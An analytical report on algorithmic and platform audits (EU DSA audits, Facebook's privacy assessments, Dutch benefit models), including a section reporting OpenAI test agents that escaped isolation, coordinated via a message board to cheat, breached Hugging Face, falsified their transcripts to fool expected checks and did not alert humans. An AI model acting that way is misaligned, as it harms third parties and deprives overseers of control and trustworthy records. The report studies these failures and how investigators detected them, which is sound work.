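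The fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% may mean that platforms improved, or that auditors left more obligations unjudged. Each column adds up to 100%, so the figures seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion. If one auditor fails a platform on an obligation and the next declines to judge it, as happened at X (formerly Twitter), the share of negative opinions falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

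Platforms began publishing the third round in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call such documents lengthy and often hard to understand. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has built a searchable library of them that cites the original page for each passage. This should make platforms and years easier to compare.

### Who decides what "timely" means

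Many of the Act's requirements use words such as "timely", "frequently" and "reasonable". Auditors can't test these requirements until someone defines the words, and in the first round of audits the platform being audited often did so.

The accounting firm EY audited Facebook's compliance with the DSA. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY used the text of the law as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. Facebook defined "timely" handling of users' complaints as handling them within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, after which it would block the offender in the relevant country for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but could find no instance in which EY told Facebook that a definition was wrong.

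The reason is that EY had agreed in its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to give opinions on legal interpretation. Its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. The EU's detailed rules for these audits partly support this position, because they require auditors to base their criteria on information that includes the platform's own benchmarks. Holznagel counters that the Act requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not with the platform's reading of it.

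He accepts that auditors who interpreted the law would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, and thinks the disagreement would be useful. Leaving interpretation to the platforms doesn't produce consistency either. *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes*, by Deloitte, another of the audit firms, found that platforms had interpreted terms in different ways. Two platforms could therefore both get a positive opinion on how quickly they respond to complaints, even if one took much longer than the other.

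Auditors can also miss a fault when they haven't defined what a rule requires. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook's and Instagram's version didn't stay switched on. EY didn't mention this as a problem. It had never specified that a user's choice had to last, so it had no criterion for testing whether it did.

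Auditors were especially cautious about algorithms. EY reported that it had checked YouTube's recommender code and documents against the company's public description, but it declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. It said that algorithms may not always work as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about other platforms. Holznagel sees these as reasons to test an algorithm, and the Act gives auditors access to the data they need.

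Many of the tests auditors ran depended on what the platform showed them. To check that Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content, EY inspected one submission and confirmed that Facebook had sent a receipt. This shows that the feature exists, but not how often it fails. A more ambitious auditor could have sent several hundred reports from ordinary accounts and timed the replies.

### X replaces its auditor

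The most difficult obligations are in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights and public debate. Auditors are supposed to judge whether a platform's measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. This test comes closer to a value audit than anything in the Illinois law, because a platform could follow all its own rules and still fail the audit.

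Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round of DSA audits and found that auditors had largely confined themselves to procedure. They checked that the platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to a measure, and had the right paperwork. If a platform hadn't settled when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, auditors recommended a clearer policy but didn't say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

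Auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok met the main risk obligations, because the European Commission was already investigating the four platforms. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes the big accounting firms, had advised auditors to do this. It says the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

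The argument has some merit, but auditors could use it to avoid judging almost anything, since someone else might always know more. Accepting it also removes the independent check on the obligations that worry the regulator most. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows the practice, and by December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed it.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions despite an open investigation, and was the only auditor to fail a platform on the risk obligations. It found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but didn't produce it. FTI also couldn't confirm that X had kept the supporting documents the law requires, so it reached no conclusion on that point.

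One of FTI's criticisms concerned the content of a rule, X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, while FTI expected it to consider that leaving the posts up might also create risk. FTI didn't say how X should balance the two, but it did ask X to examine both, which is a reasonable minimum for any audit that touches on values.

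X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the risk obligations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law means. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. FTI's negative findings disappeared from the next report without X having to resolve them. Changing auditors can be healthy, and some EU audit regimes require it, but a developer in Illinois could also change auditors without resolving the previous auditor's negative findings.

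The Commission has meanwhile used its own powers, fining X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency obligations. It also fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million over a weak risk assessment, as Finance.ua's *Евросоюз оштрафовал Temu на €200 миллионов* reports. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping, while the investigation used evidence from test purchases, in which a very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Commenting on Temu's assessment, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said that risk assessments weren't a box-ticking exercise. The point applies at least as well to auditors who check only that an assessment exists.

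### How Facebook passed

Facebook's privacy assessments came from a settlement with the FTC, which had accused the company of deceiving users about how much of their information outside apps could see. The order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have a qualified, independent professional assess it every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, which describes these requirements in the introduction to its 2017 assessment (PwC, 2018).

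PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had been "operating with sufficient effectiveness" from February 2015 to February 2017. By then, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on 87 million users, according to EPIC (2018). The data came from an outside researcher's personality quiz, which collected information about the people who took it and their friends.

PwC's conclusion could be correct by the standard it used, which was the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", as quoted in Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook*. Facebook described its own controls, and PwC checked whether they worked. Facebook allowed apps to collect friends' data when the quiz began, so the quiz could take the data without any technical control failing. To find the problem, an assessor would have had to ask whether apps should have had that permission.

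PwC's methods were also unlikely to uncover something Facebook didn't mention. Its 2015 assessment describes asking questions, observing and inspecting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018), Facebook already knew about the misuse of the data by the time PwC reported in 2017, but it isn't clear whether Facebook told PwC. Outsiders couldn't tell from the published copy, because more than half of its 54 pages were completely blacked out.

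The FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process. William Kovacic, a former Republican commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

The FTC's 2019 order, which came with a $5 billion penalty, kept the two-year cycle but changed how the assessor works. The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests, and can't rely primarily on what Facebook's management asserts. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, who reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors. Facebook must also tell the assessor and the FTC about incidents that compromise the data of 500 or more users, so the assessor should learn of another case like Cambridge Analytica.

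These changes deal with most of what went wrong in 2017. But they don't give the assessor a say in how much privacy users should have, so she could still find it hard to object to a permission that the company disclosed and the order allowed.

### False assurance

A weak audit can do harm if people believe it proves more than it does. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news reports described it as making companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which no impact ratio can prove. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of any biases, although the public version didn't seem to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor awarded "passes" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on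 anything.

An applicant who reads such a claim may decide not to complain. An employer may stop looking for problems, and a legislator may think the law has dealt with them. In Facebook's case, the regulator itself received an assurance that privacy controls were working after the company had learned that data on millions of users had been improperly shared.

Many auditors state the limits of their audits. EY, for example, states on page 7 of its report that it doesn't vouch for YouTube's algorithms. But the first round of platform audits came to almost 3,000 pages, and few users will read as far as page 7 of any report. Most will hear only that the platform passed. A short statement of what the auditor didn't test, printed next to the opinion in the same size type, would do more good than a disclaimer in an introduction.

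The audits have still been useful to people who read them closely. Holznagel relied on them to discover how many violations Facebook tolerates in a year, and Gerchick and colleagues relied on them to show how much demographic data is missing. Without the audits, the companies would be harder to check. There is a strong case for publishing an audit's evidence along with its conclusion, because in both examples the evidence was more useful.

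The greater weakness is that companies control the scope of the audits. New York employers decide whether their tools are covered by the law, platforms define the terms of their own obligations, and PwC assessed Facebook against a programme that Facebook itself had described. The rules allowed all of this. An AI law that let developers decide which of their models were risky enough to audit would probably also lead to few audits, with no way to tell whether the missing ones mattered.

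### Where audits led to changes

Snapchat is the clearest case of improvement among the platforms. Its first audit report contained negative conclusions, and the opinion in its second was "positive with comments". Mandatory audits are meant to produce this kind of improvement, although a change in how the auditor judged Snapchat could have contributed to the better result.

New York's bias audits have produced less visible change, partly because nobody has to respond to them. That may be changing. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to recognise expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. A rejected applicant could now cite an employer's published ratio of 0.6 in a lawsuit. This gives employers more reason to fix tools with bad ratios, but also more reason to decide that Local Law 144, the city's audit law,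 doesn't apply to them. Their choice will depend on whether the city starts checking compliance.

The comptroller's audit had a quicker effect, since the city agreed to most of its recommendations, though it refused some of the most important. The comptroller didn't depend on the city for fees, repeated the city's work instead of reading a description of it, and published a comparison that the city could hardly dispute. In the Gujarat trial, too, repeated measurements were part of what made factory auditors more truthful.

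Facebook's assessments eventually had consequences as well. The clean report of 2017 had given the FTC a reason to leave the company alone, but the assessor under the new order found gaps and weaknesses. In May 2023, the FTC cited those findings and proposed tighter restrictions, including a ban on making money from minors' data. Meta contested the proposal.

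## Cases in which investigators examined an AI system's records and rules

Scheduled audits seldom look closely at a single system, but investigators did so in three cases: AI agents that broke into another company during a test at OpenAI, a risk model that the Dutch tax authority used on parents, and a welfare model that Amsterdam had tried hard to make fair.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

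In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. In the test, an AI agent must break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Software was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Each agent also had written instructions to use only one specified flaw.

The agents broke both constraints. They set up a shared message board, used it to look for ways to cheat, and between 11 and 13 July got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

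After a breach, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and blamed an autonomous system of AI agents, but its records didn't show which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The two companies identified the source by comparing information. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

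By then, OpenAI's staff had seen several earlier signs of trouble, which OpenAI lists in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | No response described |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run with an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run needn't stop |
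| 5 July | An outage, after which staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service | Rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Stopped ExploitGym and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't realise how significant the message board was. A breach can go unnoticed for longer. An AI agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 came to light only in August.

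### Six days with 70,000 messages

METR and Redwood Research began a six-day investigation after an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. It covered seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, the role of training, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

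The investigators received 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, most of them extremely long, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but Wijk and colleagues write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

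The transcripts the investigators first received would have given a very incomplete picture. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found too few of those agents, and OpenAI estimated from its own larger check that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the probable source of six more.

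This check would be useful in any audit where the company selects the evidence. It worked because the messages and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, so comparing them revealed gaps in either one.

The AI agents that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The investigators estimate that the agents used about $400,000 in credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The total is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but it would be a large bill for a university group or a small state agency.

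OpenAI supplied the credits free. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, but TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI was still the toolmaker, the subject and the funder. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents. The investigators acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting. This is a milder form of the conflict of interest that paid auditors have.

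The AI readers made mistakes that took time to catch. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In a more worrying case, an AI reader's summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively by submitting a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. A second AI reader then suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

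Wijk and colleagues found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them but couldn't rule it out. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to TNW. Another company's model could have reread a random sample, but OpenAI would have had to give a competitor's software access to confidential data.

### What the transcripts showed

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

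The agent was probably right that its task was impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Breaking its instructions may have been the only way for an agent to succeed at one of these tasks.

The agents also believed that software would read their transcripts to check whether they had used the permitted flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent could have got full marks with a flag it had obtained by cheating. Auditors conducting a conformance audit of the test could have found this gap before any agent ran by asking how OpenAI would know if an agent broke the rule.

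Because of this mistaken belief, agents tried to falsify their transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the investigators found places where the record didn't match what the agent had run. All of these were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to spot. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or different runs.

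A hash chain can't detect entries that were false when they were written, so an investigator would have to compare the transcripts with a record the agents couldn't access, such as a network log.

The datasets lack a little under 10% of the agents' activity on the message board. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to edit it, although the investigators think the agents are unlikely to have changed much. The investigation also leaves unclear how training produced the behaviour. METR has said that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

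OpenAI shut down the research model that drove the attack and greatly expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert about it and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though the company built it knowing what to look for. Staff had received alerts in June and July but let the tests continue or resume, so the instruction to pause is probably more important than the extra alerts.

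### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office pays parents part of the cost of childcare. It used a model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with high scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, although Dutch and European law prohibited discrimination and limited how the office could use personal data.

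In 2018 the office still held the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted in 2014. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff who reviewed applications the model had scored as high-risk couldn't see the reasons for the score. Parents who asked for their files often received them incomplete or with whole pages blacked out, so they couldn't find out what they were supposed to have done wrong.

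Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament spent years uncovering the affair. The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its findings in July 2020, about two years after the office had stopped using nationality to score risk. It concluded that the office had broken the law by keeping second nationalities, using nationality in the model, and using nationality to look for organised fraud. The authority called the office's conduct discriminatory, and in December 2021 announced a fine of €2.75 million.

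Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many families went into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model was only part of the cause. Under the office's strict reading of the law, a parent who couldn't document a small part of her childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which parents the office investigated, but those it investigated would still have faced ruinous bills. An auditor who tested only the model would have missed much of the harm. A value audit could have described a parent with a few missing receipts to members of the public and asked them how much she should repay.

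Because the office did not store each score with the factors behind it, investigators can show that the model used nationality but not how much this affected any particular family. With those records, they could have removed nationality, recalculated the scores, and counted how many parents would not have been investigated.

The Netherlands' highest administrative court abandoned the strict repayment rule in October 2019. The tax authority had deleted the second nationalities by the summer of 2020. The government also set up a compensation scheme that offers affected parents at least €30,000.

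### Amsterdam chooses a definition of fairness

Amsterdam wanted to avoid another scandal of this kind. In 2019, it began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. Investigations can involve bank statements, meetings and home visits, and more than half find nothing wrong.

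The city put two main constraints on the model. It could not use gender, nationality or age among its 15 inputs, which included the applicant's assets and past benefits. It also had to spread its mistakes evenly, which required defining what counted as even.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four definitions using results from the first version of the model. In the formulas, TP is the number of people the model correctly flagged, FP is the number it wrongly flagged, and TN is the number it correctly did not flag.

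| What the definition compares | Formula | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | FP / everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

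Three of the measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. The city chose to measure bias by the share of each group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to divide the burden of needless investigations fairly.

An imperfect model usually cannot satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once if faulty applications are more common in one group. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, of which 100 are faulty in the first group and 200 in the second. A model flags 60% of faulty applications and 20% of sound ones in both groups. In the first group, it flags 60 applications correctly and 180 wrongly, so 75% of its flags are wrong. In the second, it flags 120 correctly and 160 wrongly, so 57% are wrong. A more accurate model can sometimes reduce two kinds of bias at once, so Lighthouse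 Reports' claim that reducing one kind always increases another seems too strong. A city still has to decide which inequality it most wants to avoid.

### The city's tests and the council's objection

The city kept unusually good records. It saved several versions of the model and measured its errors by gender, age, nationality and parenthood. It also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

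City analysts ran the first version in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, although nationality was not among its inputs. Inputs that correlate with nationality can have the same effect as including nationality, and the model had learned from past investigations that may have been biased.

The analysts reweighted the training data to correct this. They gave less weight to applications that had warranted investigation if the applicant had a non-Western nationality, and more if the applicant had a Western one. For applications that hadn't warranted investigation, they did the reverse. This removed most of the gap between the two groups. But parents who cared for children full-time, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than others, fared even worse afterwards.

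The data protection officials and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefits recipients, advocates and other representatives, opposed it. The council had persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and exclude age, but in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

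City officials could reply that caseworkers already screened every applicant, and that better screening would spare honest people a home visit. They estimated that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" on the council about the benefits system.

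Equal error rates can show that a model treats groups alike, but the council was asking whether the city should score people at all, which the city's tests could not settle. The council doesn't represent all residents, and taxpayers might have sided with the city, so its objection wasn't decisive, but it was a reason to consult more widely. The city went ahead. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), titled with the project's Dutch name, credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm, which could lead readers to think the council had supported the project.

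### What the live pilot showed

From June to August 2023, the model screened all new applications, and its choices affected applicants. The city said in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, that it would decide after the pilot whether this way of working was better for residents.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also led to more investigations rather than fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at choosing which applications deserved investigation. In late November 2023, the city announced it was shelving the project.

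Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have reduced the number of investigations by raising the score at which the model flagged someone. It found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The model had completely replaced caseworkers during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. If caseworkers had screened half of the applications, chosen at random, the city would have had a much better idea of whether the model or the mix of applicants had caused the reversal.

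Outsiders could check most of this because the city cooperated. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, recounts that Amsterdam handed over its code and documents immediately, while other agencies had stalled for months or years over similar requests. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual cases, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and sent back the totals. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the reporters saw no sign of manipulation, and their findings largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

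### Which link failed

The three failures occurred at different points in the chain from a value to a constraint, the system's behaviour and the record:

| Case | Constraint | Behaviour | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Reasonable, but some tasks were impossible under it | Broke the rules | Large and nearly complete, with some false entries |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The office's own rules violated equal treatment and punished small mistakes severely | Software and staff mostly applied those rules | Too poor to explain individual decisions |
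| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The council rejected the idea behind it | Missed the city's fairness target in the pilot | Good enough to reveal the failure within months |

At OpenAI, the main failure was in behaviour, but the damage grew because staff didn't act on what they already knew. In the benefits case, following the office's rules more closely would have made things worse, because the rules were wrong. Amsterdam's model failed a conformance test that the city had designed, and the project stopped before anyone had settled the council's larger objection.

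The Hugging Face attack shows that detailed logs are not enough to prevent harm, and Smart Check shows that a model can be biased by nationality even if nationality isn't one of its inputs. The three cases also suggest methods that could be tried elsewhere, such as checking transcripts against a separate record or testing human staff before replacing them.

These three cases can't show how often AI systems fail or how often audits catch the failure. Each is known because something went wrong and somebody published the details. Investigators are much less likely to examine a model that works well or whose faults nobody has noticed. Two of the cases involve Dutch welfare systems, and the third was a security test with the usual safeguards switched off. The cases also can't show that Amsterdam's openness caused its quicker response, because the city was running a short pilot that it could easily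 abandon, while the tax authority was defending decisions it had already made about thousands of families. To estimate how common such failures are, investigators would have to pick systems at random, perhaps from a public register like the Dutch one, and publish what they found even when nothing was wrong.
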